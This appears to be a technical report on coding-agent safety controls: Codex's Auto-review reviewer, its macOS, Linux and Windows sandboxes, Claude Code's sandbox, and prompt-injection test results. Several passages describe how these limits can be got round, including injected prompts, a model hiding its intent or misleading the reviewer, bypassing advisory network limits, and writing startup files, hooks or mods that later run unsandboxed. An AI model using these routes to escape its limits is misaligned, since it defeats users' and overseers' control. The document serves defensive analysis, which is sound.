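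The reviewer is a separate Codex agent. Unlike the reviewer in Claude Code, it receives the main agent's visible messages and the relevant tool outputs, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. It can therefore check where a job name came from, but it also reads text an attacker may have written and the main agent's arguments for its own request. The shorter input gave better results in Anthropic's tests, but those used Anthropic's own model and cases, so a different reviewer might well benefit from more context.

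Codex stops a turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of decision.

In a sample of internal sessions from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox. Including actions that never needed review, 99.93% of the agent's attempted actions went ahead. OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, so the 99.1% measures how rarely the reviewer blocks the agent. If users approve nearly everything, agreement with them is weak evidence of safety.

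OpenAI measured safety by recall, the share of bad actions or sessions the reviewer catches. Recall was 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions and 96.1% on a hard set of recorded sessions in which the reviewer had to refuse at least one action. It was 99.3% on synthetic prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data, but fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included injections that deleted or altered data. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block.

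OpenAI's 90.3% isn't directly comparable with the 83% implied by Anthropic's March figure, because OpenAI generated its overeager cases, while Anthropic collected 52 from real work. The false-alarm rates aren't comparable either. Anthropic measured refusals across all tool calls, including the many that skip review, while OpenAI's 99.1% covers only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, which are riskier on average.

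Auto-review depends heavily on the sandbox because it reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. If the agent deletes the wrong files inside the project, the reviewer never sees the action. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tasks would have happened inside the default sandbox. OpenAI says a model hiding its intentions could also do harm inside the sandbox, or make a request that looks innocent. In some cases, OpenAI's testers could mislead the reviewer into approving a command.

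### Prompt injection against both products

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products under prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't received, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

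Without a reviewer, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average in bypass mode, compared with 19.03% in Codex's Full Access mode. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent, while Auto-review may have prevented many. Most of the difference between the products probably comes from the models themselves, and Anthropic makes a similar point about the test. The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs and left out the protections in each company's own browser extension.

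That connection may also have put Auto-review at a disadvantage. Codex sends calls to external tools for review only when the tool's description or the user's settings require approval, so some of the successful attacks may never have reached the reviewer. The test used the versions available on 17 July 2026. According to Anthropic's article, OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review that could change the results.

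The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it let through in the tester study. He also wanted independent confirmation of the injection results, and preferred to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. On 27 August, Willison (2026) passed on a report from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. The two results can both be true, because Trajectory Labs tested a fixed set of attacks developed against an older Claude model, while Rehberger looked for a weakness in auto mode itself.

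## The Codex sandbox on macOS and Linux

Auto-review only decides on requests to leave the Codex sandbox, so the sandbox alone restricts most of what the agent does. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex runs commands on the user's machine within file and network limits that the user controls. Bolin writes that OpenAI wanted the agent to work in the user's existing environment, so the operating system has to restrict ordinary commands on an ordinary computer, which macOS and Linux do in quite different ways.

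*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses and chooses Codex as the most complete example of safety controls, because it combines rules, an automatic reviewer and a sandbox on three operating systems. The paper does not compare how many attacks each harness stops.

### The sandbox mode and the approval policy

Codex has two separate settings. The sandbox mode fixes what commands can reach, and the approval policy fixes when Codex must ask before acting.

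| Sandbox mode | What the agent can do without approval |
|---|---|
| `read-only` | Read files, but not edit them or use the network |
| `workspace-write` | Read files, write in the workspace and run routine commands there, with the network off unless the user turns it on |
| `danger-full-access` | Anything the user's account can do |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's approval policies. Under `on-request`, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go beyond it. Under `untrusted`, it automatically runs only known-safe read commands, and asks about commands that could change something or start other programs. Under `never`, it doesn't ask for approval. A granular policy keeps some kinds of prompt and automatically rejects others.

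The effect of the `never` policy depends on the sandbox mode, so it isn't always equivalent to bypass mode. With `workspace-write`, the agent has to finish the task within the sandbox's limits or report that it can't, which suits unattended automated jobs. `never` combined with `danger-full-access` is the Full Access mode described earlier.

### What the default allows

When Codex starts in a folder under version control, it recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request`. In other folders it recommends `read-only`, presumably because the user would have no easy way to undo the agent's edits. It may also start in `read-only` until the user says they trust the folder.

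With the recommended settings, commands can read files almost anywhere on the disk. They can write in the current directory and in temporary directories such as `/tmp`, and they have no network access. This is enough to edit a program, build it and run most tests without asking the user for approval. A faulty cleanup script can't delete files outside these directories, such as the user's photographs, but it can delete uncommitted work inside the project.

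Broad read access can expose secrets even when a command has no network access. The harness runs outside the command's sandbox and sends command output to the model, so if a command prints a password, the password becomes part of the prompt.

Users can restrict read access with permission profiles, a newer form of configuration that is still in beta. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a profile assigns each path `read`, `write` or `deny`. An entry for a more specific path overrides an entry for a broader one, and `deny` takes precedence if two entries name the same path. For example, a profile can deny access to the whole disk except the workspace and the few system directories that common tools need. It can also deny access to every environment file in the project while leaving the code writable.

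Profiles don't combine with the older sandbox settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads still sets a sandbox mode, Codex normally uses that mode and ignores the user's default profile. A user whose profile denies access to a credential file could therefore get no protection from it because of an old sandbox mode setting in another file.

The agent's web search is separate from its commands' network access. By default, the search uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to planted text, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

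### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is the macOS facility that checks a process's operations against a policy. The policy lists operations, such as reading a file, writing a file or opening a network connection, and states where the process may perform them.

On macOS, Codex prepares a policy for the selected sandbox mode and passes it, along with the command, to the built-in program `sandbox-exec`, which runs the command under that policy. The kernel then checks the command's requests against both the policy and the user's ordinary file permissions. If a test tries to write to the home directory, the kernel blocks the write, and the test gets a permission error much like the one it would get for writing to another user's file.

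The macOS version is fairly simple because one Seatbelt policy can cover both file and network access. But the policy allows or blocks operations regardless of their purpose, so if it permits writing in the workspace, it permits destructive edits as well as useful ones.

Strict limits on reading are harder to define, because an ordinary Mac program reads many system files just to start. When a user restricts reading, Codex can allow reads from system locations that OpenAI has selected, rather than from the whole system directory. If macOS can't enforce the chosen policy, Codex refuses to run the command.

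### Bubblewrap, seccomp and Landlock on Linux

On Linux, Codex combines several tools. One of them, Bubblewrap, starts a process with its own restricted view of files, processes and network. It uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes a private version of a resource that all processes normally share. *codex-linux-sandbox*, a description in Codex's source code, explains how the tools work together.

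Codex builds the command's view of the disk in layers. It starts with the whole disk read-only, makes the workspace writable, and then makes the protected paths inside the workspace read-only again. The command sees the usual directories in their usual places, but writes outside the workspace fail. When a profile restricts reading, Codex instead starts with an empty disk and adds only the permitted directories, so everything else is missing from the command's view.

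Bubblewrap also gives the command a separate list of processes, so it can't see or stop programs outside the sandbox. Codex normally adds a fresh `/proc`, the directory where Linux provides information about running processes, including their environment variables. Without a fresh `/proc`, a command might find a token in another program's environment. When network access is off, the command also gets a private network with no outside connection. A user namespace lets Codex set this up without administrator rights.

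Seccomp has the kernel run a filter before it carries out each system call a process makes. The filter can examine the call's number and numeric arguments, but it can't follow an argument to a file name stored in the program's memory. It can stop a process from opening a network connection, but it can't allow or refuse access to files by name.

Codex uses seccomp mainly to block network access. When the network is off, a command has no network to connect to, and the seccomp filter also blocks the system calls the command would use to connect. But the filter covers only the calls its developers thought to include. In February 2026, OpenAI extended it to io_uring, which lets Linux programs queue requests to the kernel without making a separate system call for each one.

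Before the command starts, Codex also sets a flag that prevents the command from gaining extra rights by loading another program. With the flag set, the specially marked programs mentioned earlier can't switch to a more powerful user ID, as they normally would.

Landlock lets a process restrict its own file access and that of its descendants. The process gives the kernel a list of directories and the rights to keep in each, and the kernel refuses any access the list doesn't cover. Landlock works on the ordinary view of the disk and needs no user namespace. But each rule covers a directory and everything below it, so Landlock can easily limit writes to the workspace but is poorly suited to protecting a directory inside it, such as `.git`.

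| Mechanism | What Codex uses it to restrict | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | Files and network on macOS | Tell a useful permitted write from a harmful one |
| Bubblewrap | The files, processes and network a command can see on Linux | Refuse one kind of system call |
| Seccomp | Network system calls on Linux | Choose between files by name |
| Landlock | Files, on the older Linux path | Easily remove one directory from a writable area |

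None of these operating-system mechanisms can allow a website by its domain name, because a program turns the name into a numeric address before it connects. Codex needs a proxy to allow sites by name.

### Why a child process keeps the limits

On both systems, Codex applies the limits before the command starts running. According to OpenAI, an early Linux version created a new thread within the Codex process, restricted that thread with Landlock and seccomp, and started the command from it. The limits applied to the command because a new process inherits the restrictions of the thread that creates it. Codex now uses a separate helper program to set the restrictions and start the command, but the command still inherits them in the same way.

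The kernel stores the restrictions with the process, copies them to each child and keeps them when a process loads a new program. A process can usually add restrictions, but it can't remove the ones it inherited. If a test runner starts an interpreter that then starts a database, the database still can't write outside the workspace.

A sandboxed command passes its limits only to the processes it starts. A program that was already running outside the sandbox keeps its own permissions, and a sandboxed command that can send it requests may get it to do things the command can't do itself. Docker, which creates containers on request, is a common example. Codex therefore also has to restrict which local services a command can contact.

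### The move from Landlock to bubblewrap

In November 2025, Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access. Version 0.81.0 added read-only mounts, the technique behind the layered view of the disk, according to OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026). On 4 February 2026, OpenAI added bubblewrap to the source code as an option. OpenAI made it the default in the source code on 11 March and released that change to users in version 0.115.

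OpenAI kept seccomp, so bubblewrap mainly took over Landlock's role. OpenAI wanted a more uniform way to make some directories writable while keeping parts of them read-only, and finer control over network access.

The change caused failures on some machines. OpenAI traced those on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, to a security profile that lets the system's own copy of bubblewrap create user namespaces but stops other copies, including the one supplied with Codex, from doing so. Codex now uses a copy installed on the machine if it finds one, and otherwise uses its own and displays a warning. It ignores any copy in the current directory, presumably so that a downloaded project can't supply a fake one.

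OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends installing the bubblewrap package and also gives a system setting that lifts Ubuntu's restriction. Installing the package seems better where it works, because the setting lifts the restriction for every program on the machine.

Codex keeps Landlock, the older system, as a fallback for compatibility. Users can select it explicitly, and OpenAI notes that some restricted container hosts can force Codex to use such a fallback. Landlock supports fewer policies, and Codex refuses any policy that Landlock can't enforce, so users should get an error when a limit is unavailable.

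### One command that needs the network

Suppose a user running Codex with its default settings asks the agent to add a date library. The agent proposes an `npm install` command. No stored rule covers the command, so Codex starts it in the sandbox.

The package manager reads the project's files, then tries to contact the server that holds the library. Seatbelt blocks the connection on macOS, and on Linux the command's private network has no connection to the outside. The package manager prints a network error and stops, and the harness appends the error to the prompt.

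The model can now request permission to rerun the command without the sandbox. Under `on-request`, Codex sends this request to the user, or to Auto-review if the user has turned it on. The user can approve the command once, approve that type of action for the session, or add the command to a permanent list of approved commands. If the request is refused, the agent has to find another way, such as using the language's built-in date functions. Under `never`, Codex sends no request, and the agent has to continue from the error.

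If the user approves, the library installs normally, but approval also removes the file limits, even though the command needed only network access. Packages can include installation scripts, and these run with all the user's rights. The approval prompt is the last control before they start, and it has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

The user could instead turn on network access for `workspace-write`. Commands then keep their file limits, but every command in the sandbox, including a script like the credential-stealing test described earlier, can reach any host.

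### The optional domain proxy

The proxy gives commands limited network access. Like the one in Claude Code, it runs outside the sandbox and forwards traffic only to hosts on a list that starts empty. On Linux, the command keeps its private network, and Codex adds a bridge from that network to the proxy. Once the bridge is running, seccomp stops the command from creating new Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine.

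An entry in the list can match one host, all subdomains of a domain, or any public host, and a deny entry always overrides an allow entry. In the example, the user could allow the package server and the installation would run with its file limits intact, which is a much smaller exception than retrying the command outside the sandbox.

Codex leaves the proxy off by default. To limit commands to the list of hosts, the user has to turn on both the proxy and network access, which is easy to get wrong. Commands still have no network if only the proxy is on, and they have unrestricted connections if only network access is on.

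The proxy also blocks connections to the user's own machine and to private networks, where databases and administration tools often accept requests without a password. It blocks public names that resolve to private addresses too. This doesn't fully prevent DNS rebinding, in which someone changes the address behind a name after the proxy has checked it. OpenAI calls the check best-effort and advises adding controls at a lower level of the network where rebinding is a concern.

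As with any allowlist, a script can still send secrets to a host the user has allowed. Wildcards make this more likely because they allow many hosts the user has never considered.

### Prefix rules

Some commands need to leave the sandbox many times a day. OpenAI's *Rules*, which describes a feature still marked experimental, lets users decide these cases in advance by the words at the start of a command:

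```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    decision = "allow",
)
```

`gh` is GitHub's command-line program. This rule lets the agent view or list pull requests outside the sandbox without a prompt, but it doesn't cover merging them. The decision can also be `prompt`, which makes Codex ask each time, or `forbidden`, which makes it block the command. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest.

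An allow rule therefore grants more in Codex than in Claude Code. In Claude Code it removes a prompt, and any sandbox the user has turned on can still apply, whereas in Codex it also removes the sandbox for that command. This is why OpenAI staff's `python` rules, described earlier, were so broad.

The words have to match exactly and in order. If the agent puts an option between `gh` and `pr`, the rule above doesn't match. Exact matching causes some extra prompts but makes it easier to predict which commands a rule covers. A rule can also include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks these when it loads the rule.

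Codex splits a simple chain of commands into its parts and applies the strictest result to the whole chain. If a script uses variables, wildcards, loops or redirected output, Codex doesn't try to split it and compares the whole script with the rules as one command. OpenAI describes this as conservative, which is true of allow rules, because permission for one part can't let the rest run outside the sandbox. But a `forbidden` rule for one part won't match the whole script either, so the sandbox and the approval policy have to stop the forbidden command.

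When the user adds a command to the allowlist from the terminal interface, Codex saves the rule in the user's home directory and applies it to later sessions in any project. Claude Code normally limits a saved shell approval to one repository. Codex may also suggest a prefix when it asks to leave the sandbox, and OpenAI advises checking it carefully. A short prefix avoids more prompts, but it also covers commands the user hasn't seen.

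A project can contain its own rules, but Codex loads them only if the user has trusted that project's configuration. Without this requirement, a stranger's repository could include rules that allow its own commands to run outside the sandbox.

### Protected paths

A protected path is a file or directory that the sandbox keeps read-only even though it is inside the writable area. In `workspace-write`, Codex protects `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`, and everything inside them.

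Codex protects `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` because a file written inside the sandbox can take effect outside it. `.git` holds the project's history and its hooks. If a sandboxed command could add a hook, the hook might run with all the user's rights the next time the user ran an ordinary `git` command. `.codex` holds the project's Codex configuration, including rules, so an agent that could edit it might give itself wider permissions for a later session. `.agents` can also hold material that later sessions load.

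In a linked working copy, `.git` is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, and Codex protects that directory too. On Linux, if a protected path doesn't exist yet, Codex blocks the place where it would be so that a command can't create it. It does the same when part of the path is a symbolic link. According to OpenAI, version 0.74.0 added protection for `.codex` in December 2025.

This protection blocks ordinary commits, which write to `.git`. The agent can edit and test a change inside the sandbox but needs approval, or a prefix rule, to commit it.

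Protected paths also cover only a few of the sensitive files. OpenAI warns users to treat changes to scripts, build steps, package manager hooks and shell startup files as sensitive, because another program or person may run them later outside the sandbox. Many of these files are part of the project that the agent is supposed to edit. For example, if the user runs tests that the agent wrote from a normal terminal, they run without the sandbox.

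### How OpenAI configures Codex for its staff

An administrator can stop users from choosing Full Access. Codex reads managed requirements from a separate file or from the company's device management system, and users can't override them. One requirement lists the permitted sandbox modes, so leaving `danger-full-access` off the list forbids it. OpenAI added this list in version 0.77.0 in December 2025. A month later, version 0.79.0 closed a gap that let an environment variable replace the managed configuration.

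Administrators list the permission profiles that users may select. Codex refuses any profile that isn't on the list, including built-in profiles that OpenAI adds in future versions. This is safer than a list of forbidden profiles, which an administrator would have to update after each release.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own set-up as of May. Its requirements permit only `read-only` and `workspace-write`, so employees subject to them can't turn off the sandbox. Requests to leave the sandbox go to Auto-review. Just over a week earlier, Trębacz and colleagues had reported that Auto-review mode already accounted for most of the tokens OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app.

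OpenAI turns on the network proxy for its staff. The published settings allow OpenAI's domains and a Microsoft login service, block a text-sharing site, and require approval for unfamiliar hosts. Web search uses only the cached index. Prefix rules let common commands, such as those for viewing GitHub pull requests or inspecting Kubernetes clusters, run outside the sandbox.

Some of these choices are looser than the product's defaults. The writable area includes an employee's whole development directory, so a mistake in one project can damage another. The settings also allow access to services on the employee's own machine, which the proxy normally blocks. The Kubernetes commands change nothing, but they may return passwords or other secrets if the employee's account can read them. These choices seem to be deliberate concessions to people who work on several projects and need local servers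 and clusters.

OpenAI also keeps the login credentials for Codex in the operating system's protected store and ties each login to its company account. It logs users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and the connections that the proxy allows or blocks. When security software reports something unusual, another AI agent compares the alert with these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. The logs can show that a strange command came from a reasonable request, which a record of processes and connections usually can't. But they help only after the command has run, and storing full prompts adds more sensitive text to protect. Codex leaves this logging off by default, and a company that turns it on must separately choose to keep the text of prompts, which Codex otherwise removes.

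## The Codex sandbox on Windows

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users could either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or switch to Full Access and let the agent run anything.

OpenAI wanted Codex to have the same default limits on Windows as on macOS and Linux, where tools such as Seatbelt and bubblewrap enforce them. In an account published in May 2026, Wiesen writes that Windows had no single equivalent, so OpenAI combined several components that Microsoft had built for other purposes.

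### Three Windows mechanisms that OpenAI rejected

AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox for applications, works well when the developer knows in advance exactly what an application needs to access. A coding agent runs shells, Git, Python, package managers, build tools and whatever else a task requires, and nobody can list beforehand everything these programs will open. Wiesen considered AppContainer's isolation strong but too narrow for this kind of work.

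Windows Sandbox is a virtual machine with a fresh desktop, which Windows discards when the session ends. It can run far more kinds of software than AppContainer and isolates them better. But Codex has to work on the user's actual copy of the project, with the tools already installed on the machine. In Windows Sandbox, someone would have to set up those tools again and move files in and out. Windows Home also doesn't include it, so many users couldn't have used it.

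Integrity levels came closer to meeting Codex's needs. Windows labels processes and files as low, medium or high, and a low-integrity process can't write to a medium-integrity file even if the file's ordinary permissions allow it. Codex could have protected the user's other files by running its commands at the low level and relabelling the workspace as low, without needing administrator rights. But the label would have opened the source code in the workspace to writes from every low-integrity process on the machine, not just Codex's.

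### The first design and its two checks

Windows identifies users, groups and login sessions by security identifiers, or SIDs. Each file and folder has an access control list that sets out what each SID may do with it. Windows also accepts synthetic SIDs, which don't belong to any real user or group. OpenAI created one for the sandbox so it could grant permissions to sandboxed commands alone.

The first design, which Wiesen calls the unelevated sandbox because it needs no administrator rights, worked as follows:

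1. The setup code created a synthetic SID called `sandbox-write`.
2. It gave that SID permission to write, execute and delete in the current directory and in any other folder the user had made writable.
3. It denied the same SID write access to the protected paths `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`.
4. Codex started each command with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows perform a second check on every write. The token listed three SIDs: `sandbox-write`, the current login session, and Everyone, a built-in group.

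A write succeeds only if the user's ordinary permissions allow it and at least one SID on the token's list also has permission.

Suppose a test run saves a results file in the project folder. The user can write there, so the first check passes. The folder's access control list also grants access to `sandbox-write`, so the second check passes and Windows writes the file. The same test then tries to change a shell startup file in the user's home directory. The first check passes because the user owns that file, but normally none of the three SIDs has write access to it, so the second check fails and Windows refuses the write.

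The second check is weaker in folders that the Everyone group can write to. Everyone is on the token's list, so a command can change files there even though OpenAI never granted `sandbox-write` access. An early version of OpenAI's *Windows* documentation calls this the sandbox's primary limitation. Codex looks for such folders and recommends that the user remove the permission.

That early documentation also describes the token as derived from an AppContainer profile, which is hard to reconcile with Wiesen's explanation of why OpenAI rejected AppContainer. The experimental version may have used part of the AppContainer mechanism, or the description may have been imprecise.

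Access control lists also require Codex to change real permissions on the user's disk, which can be slow in a large workspace. On macOS, Codex can change the limits by generating a different Seatbelt policy for the next command. A similar change on Windows may require Codex to go through the folders again and adjust their permissions.

### Why the first network limit was only advisory

Codex needed Windows Firewall to block network connections reliably, but adding firewall rules generally requires administrator rights. OpenAI wanted to avoid this, so the first design changed the command's environment instead. Codex set variables that sent web and Git traffic to an address that would not respond, and it placed dummy versions of the SSH programs ahead of the real ones in the search path. An ordinary package installation would then fail, and the agent would have to ask the user for network access.

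This limit was advisory. The environment variables only specified where programs should send their traffic, so a program could ignore them and connect directly, and Windows would allow it. With an enforced limit, the operating system itself checks the connection, whether or not the program cooperates.

Hostile code would ignore the proxy settings, but so do many legitimate programs whose own network code never reads them. If a project's test suite used such code to contact a server, the connection could succeed with no error for the agent and no approval prompt for the user.

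This sandbox therefore enforced its limit on writing, but its limit on network access was only advisory. It added no limit on reading, because a write-restricted token adds a check only to writes. The credential-stealing test script from the start of this report could have read the credential file and sent it out over a direct connection. OpenAI decided that this weakness justified a redesign, even if users would have to approve an administrator prompt.

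### Separate users and firewall rules

OpenAI needed a firewall rule that applied to a sandboxed command and all its child processes but not to the user's other programs. Wiesen found that, even with administrator rights, no available type of rule could do this while commands ran under the user's own account.

| What the rule would match | Why it didn't work |
|---|---|
| The `sandbox-write` SID | Windows Firewall can't match a SID that appears only on a token's restricted list |
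| The user | The rule would also cut off the user's ordinary programs |
| The program | A rule for Codex itself wouldn't cover the Git or Python processes it starts, and a rule for Python would block every use of Python |
| The port or address | The rule would block one kind of connection, when OpenAI wanted to block all connections from one group of processes |

OpenAI's newer design, the elevated sandbox, creates two local Windows users and runs commands under one of them. Firewall rules block all outbound connections from `CodexSandboxOffline` but don't apply to `CodexSandboxOnline`. Codex uses the online account when the permission profile grants network access, according to *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026). Windows blocks connections from the offline account whatever network code a program uses, so a program can no longer get through by ignoring proxy settings.

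Commands still run with a write-restricted token whose list contains the same three kinds of SID. But the first check on a write now uses the sandbox user's permissions instead of those of the person running Codex.

The Codex harness runs as the real user. It could create a restricted token for the sandbox user but couldn't reliably start a process with it, so OpenAI added a small program called the command runner. Codex starts the runner as the sandbox user, without the extra restrictions. The runner then creates the restricted token from its own identity and uses it to start the agent's command.

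The commands that the runner starts must not be able to modify it, because a modified runner might affect how later commands run. A March 2026 change listed in git.halfakop.ru's *Commit Graph*, a mirror of the Codex change history, put a copy of the runner in a directory where sandbox users can run it but can't modify it. Codex also encrypts the passwords of the two sandbox accounts and stores them where those accounts can't read them.

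Separate accounts also changed what commands could read. By default, one Windows user can't read another's profile directory, which normally contains that person's documents and settings. OpenAI wanted Codex to have the same broad read access as on other systems, so the setup program grants the sandbox users access to the real user's profile and to the main system and program directories. If it misses a directory that a command needs, the user can grant read access for the rest of the session.

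In February 2026, OpenAI stopped granting access to the folder that holds SSH keys and to a few other folders. The stated reason was compatibility, since OpenSSH, which uses the keys, reports a problem if any other user can read them. The change also keeps the keys away from sandboxed commands, which seems at least as valuable. Other secrets in the profile may still be readable, so the firewall rule remains important.

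### Administrator rights and setup time

The elevated sandbox needs an administrator's approval once, at setup. A separate setup program creates the accounts, permissions and firewall rules, so the harness can keep running with ordinary rights. Granting read access to large directories can take a long time, so Codex does this in the background and the user doesn't have to wait. OpenAI worked on the speed and reliability of this step in December 2025, and the following month version 0.80.0 added prompts to guide users through setting up the elevated sandbox.

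Someone using a personal computer can usually approve the setup and do nothing more. Setup is harder on company laptops. OpenAI lists several policies that can stop it, including bans on creating local users or changing the firewall. On some machines, the setup creates the sandbox users, but another policy prevents those users from starting commands.

If the elevated setup fails, Codex can fall back to the unelevated sandbox, which still enforces limits on writing but has only an advisory network limit. This is better than Full Access, but a company's strict device policy can leave its employees with the weaker sandbox, possibly on machines with access to valuable internal systems. OpenAI recommends that these employees ask their IT department to permit the elevated setup.

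Users can also run Codex inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, which provides a Linux environment on a Windows machine. Codex then uses its Linux sandbox. This setup suits people who already develop in Linux, but OpenAI warns that working on files stored in the Windows file system can be slower and cause permission problems. OpenAI recommends the native Windows sandbox for most other users.

### The move towards Microsoft's own containers

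In June 2026, less than a month after Wiesen's account appeared, Microsoft announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer specifies which files and network destinations a program may use, and MXC selects a suitable form of isolation and enforces those limits. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) names OpenAI as a partner and quotes Wiesen on combining Codex with MXC. Microsoft made MXC generally available on Windows 11 in October, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026).

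Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents, which is lightweight and keeps the command in the user's environment. MXC also offers session isolation, which runs the agent under a separate user account, similar to how OpenAI's elevated sandbox works. The October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, states that "an agent cannot be its own security authority," and both options keep the policy outside the agent's control.

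OpenAI began connecting Codex to MXC before the general release. Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a record of one Codex developer's changes, shows that Codex could run commands through MXC by 13 September. By 17 September, users could select MXC in the configuration and skip the older setup prompts. On 22 September, OpenAI added a setting that makes Codex use MXC where the machine supports it and the existing sandbox otherwise. The setting was off by default, so at that point MXC was an optional alternative to OpenAI's own sandbox.

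The default form of MXC on Windows builds on AppContainer, according to the notes in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, and needs Windows 11 version 24H2 or later. OpenAI is therefore indirectly using a mechanism it had rejected. Wiesen objected that AppContainer requires an application's needs to be known in advance. With MXC, Codex supplies the current permission profile when it launches a command, so the limits can follow the user's settings. This may answer part of the objection, though a build tool can still fail if it needs something the profile leaves out.

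MXC is also less strict than the older sandbox in some ways. When Codex uses its domain proxy, MXC can't block a command from connecting to other services on the same machine. Codex therefore allows these connections by default under MXC and reports an error if the user's settings forbid them. Sandboxed commands could therefore reach a test database or administration page that a developer runs locally. MXC also skips some checks on private network addresses, although the proxy's list of allowed domains still applies.

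By default, the older sandbox also gives commands a private desktop, which separates their windows from the user's, but Codex leaves this off under MXC. A company can restrict which of OpenAI's two older sandboxes its employees may use, such as by ruling out the unelevated one, but in the September version that restriction didn't cover MXC. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported in October that Microsoft planned to add MXC controls "soon" to Intune, its service for managing company devices.

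## The optional sandbox in Claude Code

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025 to replace many approval prompts with fixed limits. The user chooses which files and hosts the agent's commands can reach, and the operating system enforces those limits, so the agent can work within them without asking about each command. Anthropic's announcement, *Beyond permission prompts*, reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

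The 84% figure is the reduction in how often Claude Code interrupted people, not a measure of how much harm the sandbox prevented. The article doesn't describe the users or their tasks. The reduction would be smaller for someone whose tools often fail inside the sandbox.

Auto-allow is a setting that makes Claude Code approve a command automatically if the command will run in the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, auto-allow was on by default before version 2.1.324 and is now off by default. Soldani found it still on by default in version 2.1.322 on 12 November 2026, so the change is recent. Someone who turns on the sandbox without auto-allow gets the file and network limits, but every command still goes through the permission rules and the session's permission mode.

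In auto-allow mode, deny rules still block commands, and an ask rule for a particular command, such as `git push`, still causes a prompt. Claude Code also sends commands that would delete a critical directory, such as the user's home directory, through the usual permission checks.

### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic argues that the sandbox needs limits on both network access and file writes, because a command could send out SSH keys over an open network and could regain network access if it could write to any file. For example, it could change a shell startup file or a program that the user runs later, which would then run outside the sandbox.

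The `sandbox.filesystem.disabled` setting, added in July 2026, illustrates the second problem (Ishikawa, 2026, *Claude Code v2.1.215 to v2.1.216 Major Updates*). It removes the file limits and keeps the network limits, which suits users who mainly want to control where commands connect. But Anthropic warns that a command could then write startup files, programs or Claude Code's own settings and use them to widen its access on the next run. Claude Code ignores this setting in a project's files, so a downloaded repository can't use it to remove the file limits.

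The 2025 article says the sandbox leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated", but Anthropic's current documentation says the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". The documentation is more accurate, because many parts of Claude Code run outside the sandbox and users may need many exceptions.

### Which parts of the agent the sandbox covers

The sandbox is off by default. Users turn it on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. It applies only to the shell commands the agent runs and their child processes. Commands that the user types into Claude Code's shell prompt usually run outside it.

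The agent's built-in file and web tools run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules instead. A sandbox setting that hides a credential file from shell commands therefore doesn't hide it from the agent's `Read` tool, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the agent's web fetches. Hooks, local MCP servers and other helper programs that Claude Code starts also run outside the sandbox, with all the user's rights.

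When Claude Code sets up the sandbox, it adds the paths in `Read` deny rules to the list of files that commands can't open. For example, if a user denies `Read(./.env)` and turns on the sandbox, a test script can't open that file. The rule alone wouldn't stop the script. Claude Code also adds the domains in web-fetch rules to the sandbox's network lists.

Mods are harder to contain because any process a mod starts runs outside the sandbox. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that mods the agent writes turn on without asking in auto mode and bypass mode, even if an administrator has forbidden unsandboxed commands. An agent may therefore be able to run programs outside the sandbox by writing a mod.

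Anthropic advises against relying on this sandbox alone for fully unattended runs, because it limits only shell commands. For those runs, Anthropic recommends a boundary around the whole Claude Code process.

### Reading, writing and protected paths

By default, a sandboxed command can write to the working directory, a per-user temporary directory, and any directories the user has added to the session. It can read almost everything else. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so users have to specify which ones to hide.

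Users can also restrict reading more broadly. The setting that limits reads to the working directories also stops sandboxed commands from reading most of the home directory. Alternatively, a user can deny reads of the home directory but allow reads of the project inside it, because the entry for the narrower path takes precedence.

Some tools need to write outside the project. For example, `kubectl`, which manages Kubernetes clusters, keeps its configuration in the home directory. The user can make that one location writable and keep the other limits in place.

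Claude Code protects `.git` less strictly than Codex does. It blocks writes only to the hooks and configuration inside the directory, so the agent can commit without leaving the sandbox. But a faulty command can also damage the commit history, which the Codex sandbox would prevent.

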